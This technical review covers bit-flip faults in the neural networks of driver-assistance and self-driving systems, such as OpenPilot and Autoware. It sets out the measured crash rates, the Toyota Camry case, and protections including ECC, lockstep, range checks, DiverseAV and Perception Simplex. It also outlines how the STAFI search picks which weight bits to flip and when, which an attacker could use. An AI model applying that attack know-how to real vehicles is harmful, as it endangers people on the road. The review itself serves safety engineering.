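| Where the researchers flipped two bits | Learning by Cheating: hazard | OpenPilot: hazard | OpenPilot: collision | OpenPilot: control returned to driver |
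|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A random weight | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| One of the top 500 weights | 12% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| One of the top 50 weights | 14% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Every hazard with Learning by Cheating ended in a crash, because the program has no safety checks. The hazards typically began one to two seconds into the run. In a separate left-turn test, a fault misplaced only one of the five points, but the car turned too wide and hit a wall.

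Two bits chosen at random out of 32 include the top exponent bit, the most damaging one, 6.25% of the time. Random flips caused crashes at a similar rate, 5.9%, so that bit may have caused most of them. Flips in the top-ranked weights caused crashes more often than that, so other bits must matter there too.

OpenPilot had far fewer collisions than hazards because it often handed control back to the driver. With random faults, it usually did so because its planner could not find a workable path, which triggered an alarm in 19.8% of runs. A fault that produces an impossible path is easier to detect than one that produces a plausible but wrong path. With faults in the top 50 weights, the alarm appeared in only 4.0% of runs, although hazards were almost nine times as common.

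Schmedding and colleagues count a handover as successful mitigation, but they did not test whether a person would react in time. The low collision rate therefore applies only to a car with an attentive driver, and a driverless taxi would need some other fallback.

### Choosing the exact bits

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAFI, a method that searches for which bits to flip within a network's most important weights. STAFI starts with OpenPilot's 100 most important weights. It flips one candidate bit at a time, measures how far the planned path moves in the desired direction, and keeps the flip with the largest effect. It then repeats the search for a second bit.

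STAFI also chooses when to introduce the fault. For example, if a fault causes acceleration, STAFI introduces it when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and would reach that vehicle's current position in less than about 2.5 seconds. It introduces steering faults when the car is close to the edge of its lane.

In the CARLA simulator, the car collided with something in 85.5% of 400 runs with faults. It hit something at the side in 61% of runs and the vehicle in front in 24.5%. The car started each run at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The runs covered five kinds of fault, each repeated 20 times in each of four scenarios: a bend, a vehicle slowing at a junction, a vehicle stopping for an obstacle, and a vehicle cutting in.

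| Choice of bits | Choice of time | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 0% |
| STAFI search | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| STAFI search | Critical moment | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing the moment raised the total only from 80.5% to 85.5%, so most of the effect came from choosing the bits. Better timing also made collisions happen sooner, after an average of 5.1 seconds instead of 6.9.

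Steering faults left the least time to respond. Faults that steered the car to the right caused a lane departure after 1.3 seconds on average and a side collision after 2.9 seconds. Even a driver who noticed the lane departure at once would have had only about 1.6 seconds to prevent the collision. Zhao and colleagues also report that such faults can delay or suppress OpenPilot's warnings.

The comparison with random faults favors STAFI, because all the baseline tests flipped only sign bits, while STAFI's search could also choose the far more damaging exponent bits. The paper's headline result, that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative, depends on this comparison. The sign-bit restriction probably also explains why the ranking method did so badly here. Flips in the top 50 weights caused hazards in about 1% of runs, compared with 22.7% in the study by Schmedding and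 colleagues, who did not restrict flips to sign bits.

Zhao and colleagues then tested OpenPilot 0.10.3, a newer version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. They used only two scenarios and only faults meant to cause acceleration. The car hit the vehicle in front in 27.5% of runs and had no side collisions. The same type of fault in the older version caused forward collisions in 43.75% of runs and also no side collisions. The newer version may be somewhat more robust, but the mix of scenarios was different, and the results come from about 40 runs.

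### From test results to crashes on the road

None of these percentages is a crash rate per mile or per hour. Each gives the chance of a hazard or collision after a particular kind of fault has already occurred. A rate for real traffic would need two more numbers:

crashes per hour = faults per hour × share that the hardware lets through × share that cause a crash

Suppose double-bit errors occur at 10 FIT in the memory holding a network's weights, and no car responds to the memory's alarm. A fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would have three or four such errors a year. At OpenPilot's hazard rate of 2.6% for random flips, these errors would cause about one hazard every ten years across the whole fleet. At STAFI's rate of 85.5%, they would cause about three collisions a year, but only if every particle happened to strike the worst bits. The rates for random flips are therefore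 the better guide to natural faults, while STAFI's rate is closer to what an attacker who could choose the bits might achieve.

The studies also differ in what they corrupted and for how long:

| Study | Corruption | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, random bit flips | Result of one GPU instruction | One calculation | No hazards in 2,400 runs |
| Jha and colleagues, search | Output of one module, set to a chosen wrong value | One picture | Hazards in 82% of 561 runs |
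| Schmedding and colleagues, random flips | Two bits of one weight | Whole run | Hazards in 2.6% or 5.9% of runs |
| Zhao and colleagues, search | Two selected bits in the weights | From the chosen moment to the end | Collisions in 85.5% of runs |

Error-correcting codes (ECC) limit how far the weight experiments apply to real cars. With standard ECC, two flipped bits in one weight would trigger an alarm, normally the next time the computer read that weight. In the Sony Honda computer, this should take about a tenth of a second. The results apply to a car with ECC only if it keeps driving with the corrupted weight after the alarm.

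A car without ECC, or with ECC switched off, would get no such alarm. Schmedding and colleagues found that single flips in an exponent caused more hazards than double flips, which often hit less important bits. Triple flips, which ECC can miss, also caused more hazards than double flips but should be much rarer.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to robotaxis. Learning by Cheating and OpenPilot have small networks and rely mainly on cameras, whereas a robotaxi may have lidar, radar and separate software to check its path. Those safeguards should stop some errors, as they did in NVIDIA's system. But a robotaxi's larger networks occupy more memory, so particles would strike their weights more often. The simulations also covered only a few roads and traffic situations, and DriveFI's search shows how much the outcome depends on the situation.

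### Tests on real driving computers

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real automotive computer drives a simulated car. The simulator sends camera images to the computer, which sends back driving commands. This captures delays and other hardware effects that a purely simulated system can miss. *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a platform, and *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports further tests on it.

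The driving software ran on NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier and Orin boards. It processed images ten times a second and issued commands a hundred times a second. The researchers flipped bits in the processors' registers, which hold numbers during a calculation. They injected one, three or five faults into perception, planning or control while the simulated car followed another vehicle, took a sharp bend or overtook.

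Faults in control did the most harm, and faults in perception did the least. Yuan and Kurdahi report that sharp bends were especially sensitive to control faults, because a wrong command there quickly made the car fail, and that the success rate dropped further as faults increased. Overtaking was more sensitive to faults in planning, because it depends on well-timed decisions. Following another vehicle was the most stable task.

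This fits DriveFI's results, in which the search often selected faults in the throttle command and the controller's input. A wrong number in perception still has to pass through tracking, planning and smoothing, while a wrong control command goes almost straight to the wheels. But control software does far less calculation than a neural network, so a random fault is less likely to hit it. The tests also provide little evidence about corrupted weights, because a flipped bit in a register usually lasts only until the software overwrites it.

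Losing camera images could be more harmful than a few flipped bits. When the system lost 10% of its images, it completed 94.16% of the vehicle-following runs but only 54.58% of the overtaking runs. These figures measure whether the car completed its task, so not every failure was a collision.

Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted to make such tests quicker to prepare. They trained a language model to turn an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault into a new test, and estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The modules ranked in the same order in the generated tests as in the original ones. However, the researchers had used results from the original platform to correct the model's training examples, so the match is not fully independent confirmation.

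These tests used real computers, but software tools created the faults. A more direct test would expose processors to a particle beam and compare the effects with those of simulated faults. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019), which describes DriveFI's forerunner, lists this as future work.

### Has a bit flip already caused a fatal crash?

Schmedding and colleagues state that transient faults "have already contributed to vehicle crashes", and Zhao and colleagues refer to real-world incidents. Both papers cite the same news article, Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013), whose headline attributes a death to a single bit flip. Zhao and colleagues also cite two papers on bit-flip attacks, including one on the GPUHammer laboratory experiment.

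Safety Research & Strategies (2013) describes a crash in September 2007, when a 2005 Toyota Camry went out of control on a motorway exit in Oklahoma, killing one woman and seriously injuring another. The car had no self-driving system, and the lawsuit was about its electronic throttle. In 2013, a jury blamed Toyota's engine control software, and the company settled before the jurors could decide on further punishment.

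The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, argued that memory corruption had stopped an important part of the engine software, known in court as Task X. The operating system stored one bit for each task showing whether it should run. If that bit changed from 1 to 0, Task X would stop, and the throttle could stay at its last setting. After reading part of the testimony, Ladkin (2013) noted in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* that the car's control board apparently had no hardware error detection and correction. Koopman (2014), who also testified for the plaintiffs, points to 150 feet (46 metres) of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver was braking.

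Barr told the court that this explanation was more likely than not, which is a weaker claim than having found a flipped bit. Testimony reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) also did not establish whether a software bug or a hardware fault had corrupted the memory.

David Cummings, who wrote that article, does not find the theory credible. The Camry had a second processor that checked for a mismatch whenever the driver pressed or released the brake. If Task X had stopped, this processor should have closed the throttle about 0.2 seconds after the driver next pressed the brake. Cummings argues that if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the throttle would already have been closed. Barr's alternative theory was that the memory holding the throttle setting had also become corrupted. In the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article, Cummings objects that nobody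 presented evidence that either corruption had happened or identified a bug that had caused it.

Both sides had some stake in the dispute. Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs, and Cummings discloses that several carmakers hired his company after he reviewed the trial material.

NASA had investigated Toyota's electronics for the US road safety regulator before the trial. NASA's report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, listed single event upsets, which are disturbances such as bit flips caused by particle strikes, among the possible faults. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. This does not rule out a bit flip, because a transient fault leaves no physical damage and a restart can erase the corrupted data.

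The jury accepted that software had caused the crash, but the trial did not establish that a bit had flipped or that a particle strike was the cause. The case is a reasonable example of the danger of leaving critical memory unprotected, but it does not show that bit flips have killed people on the road.

Records from test driving provide little further evidence. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues cite their earlier analysis of California reports, which attributed as many as 36% of disengagements (occasions when a test car stopped driving itself) to computer system problems. That category includes much more than bit flips, and most disengagements do not end in a crash. Companies may have more precise data from their own tests, but the Kayotee paper withholds all its numerical results for NVIDIA's system as proprietary.

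## How can corrupted computation be detected and corrected?

No single method catches every hardware error, so designers combine several. Error-correcting codes protect stored numbers, and duplicated processors check calculations. Software can also look for implausible values or compare two copies of the driving program. Methods that need little extra computation mostly catch large errors. Any method that raises alarms will sometimes raise false ones.

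### Protecting stored numbers

An error-correcting code (ECC) can repair a single flipped bit in a word of memory, and the car keeps driving. If two bits in the word flip, the code can only report the error, and the program stops. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes stopping as inadvisable in a safety-critical system. It cites a field study of DDR4, a common type of memory, in which faults that affected several bits were as common as single-bit faults.

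Two flips in a word can come from one fault, or they can accumulate over weeks. Memory scrubbing deals with the slow kind. The memory controller reads through the whole memory in the background, repairs single flips and writes the corrected words back. If a word suffers r flips an hour on average and the controller scrubs it every T hours, double flips accumulate in that word at a rate of about

r²T / 2 per hour

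Scrubbing memory twice as often halves the number of accumulated double flips. Scrubbing uses some of the memory's bandwidth, and it can't help when one fault corrupts several bits at once.

Memory error rates vary widely by memory type. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon et al., 2026) compares two large fleets whose memory chips did not correct errors internally. Servers with DDR4 averaged 0.07 errors per memory device per month, while accelerators with HBM2, a fast memory made of stacked chips, averaged 35. Newer chips correct many errors internally, but not all. During 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) with HBM3, Meta recorded 72 interruptions from memory errors that the hardware could not correct, or about 3,400 FIT (failures per billion hours) per GPU. Cars generally use other kinds of memory, so this rate doesn't predict theirs, but it shows that error correction alone doesn't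 make memory errors negligible.

Ko and colleagues propose protecting the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits. Their method, RangeGuard, sorts possible values into a few ranges and gives each range a 4-bit label. The memory stores check bits calculated from the labels. When the computer reads the data, it recalculates the labels and uses the check bits to find any that have changed. It then replaces each damaged value with a typical value from the correct range.

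This saves space because repairing a 32-bit value exactly can take 64 check bits if all its bits may be wrong, whereas repairing its label takes 8. In simulations, an unprotected small language model could lose much of its accuracy from one badly placed bit flip. With RangeGuard, it remained accurate when one bit in a million was wrong. However, the repaired values are approximate, and RangeGuard does not correct flips that leave a value in its original range.

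Schmedding and colleagues keep exact copies of only the weights that most affect the network's answers. The program can then repair these weights without storing the whole network several times.

### Duplicating the calculation

The most direct way to detect a processor's arithmetic errors, which ECC cannot detect, is to do each calculation twice. In dual-core lockstep, two identical processor cores run the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart, and a comparator checks that their outputs match. This catches both transient and permanent faults, provided they affect only one core. The comparator cannot identify which core is wrong, and it detects no error if both cores received the same corrupted input.

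Lockstep roughly doubles the size of a core, which is acceptable for small processors. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commercial core with lockstep and ECC that was certified in 2025 to level D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The paper describes self-driving computers as combining different levels, with braking and steering at level D and perception at level B.

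With three copies, a voter can choose the majority answer and the car can carry on. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the vote fails when at least two copies do:

P = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 10⁻⁶, P is about 3 × 10⁻¹². But the copies may share a power supply, a clock or a software bug that makes all three fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. If one failure in a hundred is of this kind, P rises to about 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times as high. An adversarial sticker has a similar effect, because identical copies that see the same sticker give the same wrong answer.

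In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared the overhead of several methods on Autoware, the open-source driving software. They flipped bits in the processors and measured how often the final driving command changed.

| Protection | Processing time | Power used by the driving computer | Faults that changed the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | 175 W | 46.5% |
| Outlier detection | 245 ms | 175 W | 24.2% |
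| Running the software twice on the same hardware | 347 ms | 175 W | 11.7% |
| Three copies of the hardware, with voting | 164 ms | 473 W | 0% |
| Two copies, with saved states to return to | 610 ms | 324 W | 0% |
| Selective protection | 173 ms | 175 W | 0% |

Running every computation twice adds 183 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.7 metres. Saving and restoring states adds a delay in which the car travels almost nine metres. Tripling the hardware adds no delay, but the extra power it uses would cut an electric test vehicle's driving time from 7.7 hours to 5.6.

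A more worrying weakness of outlier detection is that it may flag a legitimate sudden change in a command as an error and replace the command with an average of recent values. Such false alarms caused 97.3% of the protection failures in the software node that passes commands on to the vehicle. They could suppress emergency braking, which involves a sudden change in commands.

Wan and colleagues propose selective protection, which uses outlier detection for perception and for locating the car, and duplicate hardware for planning and control. Planning and control need little computing but are sensitive to errors. For example, the node that passes on commands takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but 80.2% of the faults injected there reached the final command. They say the protected system can satisfy ASIL D, but finding no propagated errors in a set of tests does not establish a failure rate per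 billion hours.

*BRAUM* (Gan, Whatmough and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of Autoware, also favoured selective protection. Selective protection reduced the share of errors that reached the final command by 90.1% and used 47.2% less computing time than protecting everything. None of the errors injected into perception counted as reaching the command, but the researchers counted a command as corrupted only if it was far outside its normal range. That test might not catch an error that makes the car fail to detect a pedestrian and keep driving at an ordinary speed.

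Current vehicle computers also use duplication. Wan and colleagues report that Tesla's self-driving chip duplicates all its processing logic, with one copy as a backup, and that NVIDIA's Orin chip supports full duplication and lockstep. NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* lists two computers in the Hyperion vehicle platform, both based on the newer Thor chip. According to *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*, the platform's redundant computers, sensors and safety mechanisms meet all ASIL D requirements. A second computer can take over if the first one crashes, but it helps detect silent errors only if the two computers' results are compared.

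### Testing for permanent faults

A car's computer can test itself for permanent damage when the car starts, while it is parked, or in short breaks between tasks. Built-in circuits send known patterns through the logic and compare the results with the correct ones. NVIDIA (2026) lists this kind of self-test among the safety features of the robotics version of Thor, along with ECC and monitors for temperature, clock and voltage. The chip also has a safety island, a section kept apart for safety functions. An earlier NVIDIA brief also shows a separate safety microcontroller.

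Self-tests add little overhead while the car is driving, but they can't catch a particle strike, which leaves no damage to find. They also miss defects that appear after the test or only at certain temperatures and voltages. Their coverage can be limited too. Tung and colleagues found that one representative GPU program could exercise only 1,507 of 6,925 possible fault locations. Built-in tests can reach more of the circuit because they set its internal storage cells directly, which makes them much stronger than a program that only does some arithmetic and checks the answer.

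### Strengthening the most important latches

Designers can also make errors less likely in the first place by strengthening latches, the storage cells inside the calculating circuits, against particle strikes. The stronger designs take up more space. Li and colleagues compare three:

| Latch design | Reduction in error rate | Size compared with a normal latch |
|---|---|---|
| Strike suppression | 6.3-fold | 1.15 times |
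| Redundant node | 37-fold | 2 times |
| Triplicated | 1,000,000-fold | 3.5 times |

Selective latch hardening uses the strong designs only where errors do the most harm, mainly in the high exponent bits. If 5% of the latches caused 99% of the harmful errors, triplicating just those would add 12.5% to the total latch area and make harmful errors about 100 times rarer. Li and colleagues mixed all three designs and reduced the latch error rate 100-fold with about 20% more latch area.

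Hardening latches adds little to the chip's total area and raises no false alarms. But designers have to choose which latches to harden before the chip is manufactured, and the best choice depends on the number format. Hardened latches also can't correct errors from a defective multiplier, because the number they receive is already wrong.

### Checking a multiplication with sums

Most of a neural network's work is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a cheap way to check the result. Suppose the computer multiplies A by B to get C:

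A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by those two sums gives 41 and 93, which should equal the row sums of C, and they do. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93. The difference shows that the second row contains an error of 8.

To find the column, it repeats the check with each number multiplied by its column position. The second row is now off by 16, which is twice its error of 8 in the first check, so the error is in the second column. Subtracting 8 there corrects it. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications, while each check takes about a million.

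*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) applies this idea to the 16-bit arithmetic of GPUs. Rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors. The method also assumes that A and B were correct. If a weight in B was already corrupted, the sums still agree because the multiplication itself was done correctly. To detect this, the computer would need to compare B with sums saved before the fault.

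### Range checks and clipping

A range check looks for activations that are implausibly large or small. To set one up, Li and colleagues run the network on representative images, record the lowest and highest activation in each layer, and widen each range by 10% to allow for new images. When the network is in use, the computer raises an alarm if an activation falls outside its layer's range.

For example, if a layer's values normally range from −2 to 40, the limits are −2.2 and 44. Checking against these limits detects an activation that jumps from 0.3 to 10³⁸, but not one that drops from 30 to 12, because 12 is still within the limits.

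On three image networks with floating-point numbers, the check caught an average of 92.5% of the faults that changed the network's answer (its recall) and had a precision of 90.2%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that were justified, but Li and colleagues calculate it from the number of harmless faults detected per injected fault. Their figure probably means that 9.8% of all injected faults were harmless but still raised an alarm. If 0.3% of flips change the answer, 10,000 flips would then cause about 28 useful alarms and 980 unnecessary ones.

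The range check works especially well for single bit flips in stored floating-point weights. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, when such a flip pushed activations out of range, the network gave a wrong answer or an invalid number more than 99% of the time. Nearly all the wrong answers came from flips in the top exponent bit, which produce huge values that a range check can detect.

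Ranger, from Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, corrects the value instead of raising an alarm. It replaces each activation x with

min(max(x, lower limit), upper limit)

If a layer has an upper limit of 40, an activation of 10³⁸ is reduced to 40. The new value is still wrong, but the network can often tolerate an error of that size. In one example, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.6° to −46.5°, and Ranger corrected it to 156.9°.

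Chen and colleagues tested eight networks, mostly with 32-bit fixed-point numbers. In the six that classified images, Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. Resilience improved by a factor of about 3 to 50 across the tests. Ranger helped least in a steering network from NVIDIA, where it reduced the share of harmful faults from 20.42% to 7.35%. The network's last step converts its output to an angle in a way that magnifies small errors.

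Ranger increased the number of calculations by about 0.5% and did not reduce accuracy on undamaged hardware. The tests did not include faults in the final layer, where clipping is not very effective, so that layer needs another form of protection.

Clipping an out-of-range value to the limit still leaves an unusually strong signal, so some methods set the value to zero instead. Designers can also use activation functions that cannot produce large values. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that such functions help contain errors. Most of the remaining errors from flips in the top exponent bit came from weights between 1 and 2 in magnitude. The flips turned these weights into "not a number", which no limit can repair.

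### Why in-range errors escape

A range check detects values outside a layer's expected range, so it misses faults that produce a wrong value within that range. For example, an activation that ranges from 0 to 10 might respond to the outline of a pedestrian. If a fault changes it from 8 to 0, the network may miss the pedestrian, but the check will not detect the fault because 0 is a normal value when the road is empty.

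Permanent faults often cause errors that range checks miss, since nearly all the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' GPU simulations were zeros or ordinary-looking numbers. Tests that flip one exponent bit at a time therefore make range checks look more effective than they would be on a worn or defective chip.

Short number formats weaken range checks further. Chen and colleagues did not test 8-bit numbers but expected Ranger to work with them. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in 91% of the activation layers in its 8-bit networks, Ranger's limits were the lowest and highest values that the format could hold. Ranger could not clip anything in those layers because no fault could push an activation past the limits. The format prevents huge errors, but smaller ones go undetected.

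A newer approach, *ESupNNet* (2026), adds a small second network that reads the main network's final scores and estimates whether a corrupted weight has affected them. The main network needs no changes or retraining. In principle, the second network can detect an unusual combination of scores even when each score is within its normal range. But it can't detect a fault that makes the main network produce the same scores for a street with a pedestrian as for an empty street.

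### Comparing two copies that see different pictures

DiverseAV, described in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022), checks the driving commands for errors. It runs two copies of the driving software on the same processor, with one receiving the odd-numbered frames and the other the even-numbered frames. Because the road changes little from one frame to the next, the copies should give similar throttle, brake and steering commands.

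A transient fault normally affects only one copy, so the two copies' commands diverge. A permanent fault affects both, but differently, because the faulty circuit processes different numbers for each. Raising a pixel's red, green and blue values from 95 to 96 makes no visible difference but changes 18 of its 24 bits. In real driving video, half of all pixels changed by at least 8 bits between frames.

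DiverseAV bases its alarm thresholds on the largest differences between the copies recorded during long drives without faults, with separate thresholds for different speeds, accelerations and rates of turning. It averages the differences over a few frames, so a brief disagreement when the car starts to brake does not set off the alarm.

The researchers then injected about 3,000 transient and permanent faults into the GPU during three simulated hazards: a vehicle braking ahead, a vehicle cutting in and a crash ahead. They counted a fault as dangerous if the car collided or strayed at least two metres from its normal path.

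| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One copy with outlier detection | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Two copies on separate processors with the same frames | 0.18 | 0.84 |

Of DiverseAV's alarms, 87% were for dangerous faults. A single copy did badly because the controller smoothed the faulty commands until they looked normal, while ordinary braking often looked like an outlier. The copies on separate processors caught most of the dangerous faults but also reacted to many harmless ones. Their outputs did not match bit for bit even without a fault, so testing for equality would not have worked.

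DiverseAV doubled memory use but raised GPU use only from 14% to 15%, since each copy processes half the frames. The car's path stayed within 50 centimetres of its usual one. Its alarms typically came more than a second before a collision.

Jha and colleagues put the chance of a missed hazard at about 0.001, or 4 cases in 3,189 runs, but that figure includes the many runs in which nothing dangerous happened. Among the dangerous faults, DiverseAV had a recall of 0.87, so it missed about one in eight. This estimate is uncertain because fewer than 40 of the injected faults were dangerous.

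The researchers also assumed that ECC protected the memory and that the car had a fallback to bring it to a safe state after an alarm. DiverseAV cannot identify which copy is right, so its alarm would be of little use without a fallback.

### The cost of false alarms

At 30 frames a second, a detector checks 108,000 frames an hour. Even a tiny false alarm rate per frame therefore adds up quickly:

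| False alarm rate | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 frames | 5.6 minutes |
| 1 in a million frames | 9.3 hours |
| 1 in a billion frames | 386 days of continuous driving |

If every alarm started the fallback, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would cause a needless fallback about every nine hours of driving. A taxi that drives 20 hours a day would have about two a day, and a fleet of 1,000 such taxis would have more than 2,000 a day.

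The first row of the table is realistic for a simple range check. When Chen and colleagues ran one network on 50,000 undamaged images, 5 of them produced values outside Ranger's limits. Clipping those values did no harm, but using the same limits to trigger a fallback would stop the car every few minutes. Wider limits would cause fewer false alarms but let more real errors through.

DiverseAV raised no false alarms in 150 fault-free runs. Each run lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so the test covered at most two and a half hours of driving. The true rate could still be one or more false alarms an hour.

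Real faults are so rare that most alarms may be false even with a good detector. If harmful silent errors occur at 10 FIT, or once in 100 million hours, a detector that raises a false alarm every nine hours would raise about 11 million false alarms for every harmful error. A car therefore needs a quick way to check an alarm before it stops using its main driving system.

### Recomputing, reloading or stopping

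The simplest check is to process the same frame again. If a particle strike caused a transient error, the second result will normally be correct and the car can use it. Repeating the calculation won't clear a false alarm caused by an unusual picture, because a healthy computer will produce the same unusual value again. Corrupted weights and permanent faults also tend to cause the same error again.

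| Response | Transient error in an activation | Corrupted weight | Permanent processor fault | Unusual picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute on the same hardware | Corrects it | Error remains | Error usually remains | Same alarm |
| Reload the weights and recompute | Corrects it | Corrects it | Error usually remains | Same alarm |
| Recompute on separate hardware with its own weights | Corrects it | Corrects it | Avoids it | Same alarm |

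When the network produces an unusual value, the car could first repeat the computation on separate hardware. If the result is the same, the likely cause is the image rather than the processor. If the result differs, the car could reload the network's weights, and if that does not help, the processor is probably damaged.

Rerunning the detector on a suspect frame may take too long. Chen and colleagues cite a detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per frame in a system that allows 33. Processing a frame twice would take 51 milliseconds and miss the deadline. The computer could instead skip the frame and let the tracking software estimate where objects have moved. A car at 20 m/s travels about 70 centimetres between frames, so the system can usually tolerate losing one frame but not many in a row.

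The time it takes to reload a network's weights depends on the network's size. At 32 bits each, OpenPilot's 5.8 million weights take up 23 megabytes. Schmedding and colleagues count 74 million weights in the main image-processing layers of Baidu's Apollo, which take up 297 megabytes. If the storage delivers one gigabyte a second, reloading takes about 0.02 seconds for OpenPilot and 0.3 seconds for those Apollo layers. A computer that keeps a checksum for each block of weights can find the damaged block and reload only that block. If the memory cell itself is defective, the computer also has to move the weights to a different address, or the error will return.

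A car that is already close to an obstacle may not have time for any of this. It then has to start the fallback on the first alarm, at the risk of stopping unnecessarily. A confirmed permanent fault also requires the fallback, which must run on hardware that the fault has not affected.

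## What can catch a wrong output when the computer is working correctly?

A different sensor, a different detection method or knowledge of how objects behave can reveal a wrong output from a computer that is working correctly, but a second copy of the same computer can't. If stickers on a stop sign make a neural network miss it, two computers running that network on the same image will both miss the sign, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. This is a common-cause failure, as when two computers fail because they share a faulty power supply. Each of the other checks also misses some errors, and most work better for obstacles than for signs.

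### How different must the second network be?

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well an attack on one network works on others. The Qualcomm researchers took 1,000 street pictures and changed the pixels by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps to mislead one network, whose weights they knew. They then ran other networks on the same altered pictures. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which rises as a network finds more objects and reports fewer false ones, up to a perfect score of 100.

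| Network | Relation to the attacked network | Normal score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | The target itself | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Same backbone | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Deeper version of the backbone | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin transformer | Different backbone | 31.8 | 17.0 |

Sharing a backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the picture, mattered more than sharing the rest of the design. Even the network with a different backbone lost almost half its score, so a second camera network only partly removes the common cause of failure. DiverseAV, which gives successive frames to two copies of the same software, has the same weakness because the sticker appears in every frame.

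### A simpler detector that can apply the brakes

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pairs the neural network with an obstacle detector that has no learned weights. The ordinary software drives the car, while a small safety program looks for obstacles in the lidar data by geometry alone. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety program brakes.

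The lasers in a lidar sit one above another, each at a slightly different angle. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit the ground at different distances but the same height, so a line between the two points is level. When the next beam hits the back of a car, the line to that point rises steeply. The detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, marks a point as an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

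Because the rule is so simple, the researchers could work out what it is certain to detect. A beam that leaves a lidar at height H and points down at an angle ξ has, at distance D, a height of

h = H − D × tan ξ

An obstacle tall enough to catch two beams always changes the slope enough to be detected. One beam is enough if the slope from the last ground point is steep. The researchers used this geometry to derive the height of the shortest obstacle that the detector always finds at each distance. For the main lidar on Waymo's research vehicles, that height was below half a metre at distances up to 75 metres. Nobody has managed a comparable analysis for the large networks that cars use.

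The safety program compares its own list of obstacles with the network's whenever either list changes. If something the network has reported covers an obstacle, the program does nothing. Otherwise it calculates whether the obstacle could get into the car's path before the car can stop, and brakes if so.

This protects the car only if it is slow enough to stop within the distance D at which detection is certain. During the computing delay L, the car travels v × L, and it then needs v² / (2a) to brake. Setting the sum equal to D gives the highest safe speed:

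v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the researchers' simulation, the car could brake at 7.5 m/s², and the detector was certain to find the back of a saloon car from about 21 metres. This gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The calculation allowed only 10 milliseconds for computing, although the researchers' own worst measured times for detection and decision add up to 48 milliseconds. Using that figure lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s, and adding a wait of up to a tenth of a second for the next lidar scan would lower it to about 16.7 m/s. The method remains valid after this correction, but the published limit is slightly too high.

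### The conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away from the car and are taller than a minimum height, which a regulator would have to set. At 75 metres, an obstacle must also be at least 17 centimetres wide, or it may fall between two laser pulses. At least one beam must hit the ground between the car and the obstacle, so the car needs extra sensors mounted low to detect very close obstacles.

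The most demanding condition is that every beam hitting something solid must return a measurable echo. Fog, rain, smoke and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can all prevent this. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold, so dense fog would reduce a 75-metre range to less than one metre. The researchers also exclude deliberate interference with the lidar. Perception Simplex could therefore catch an obstacle that a printed pattern hides from the camera, but not one that a laser removes from the lidar data.

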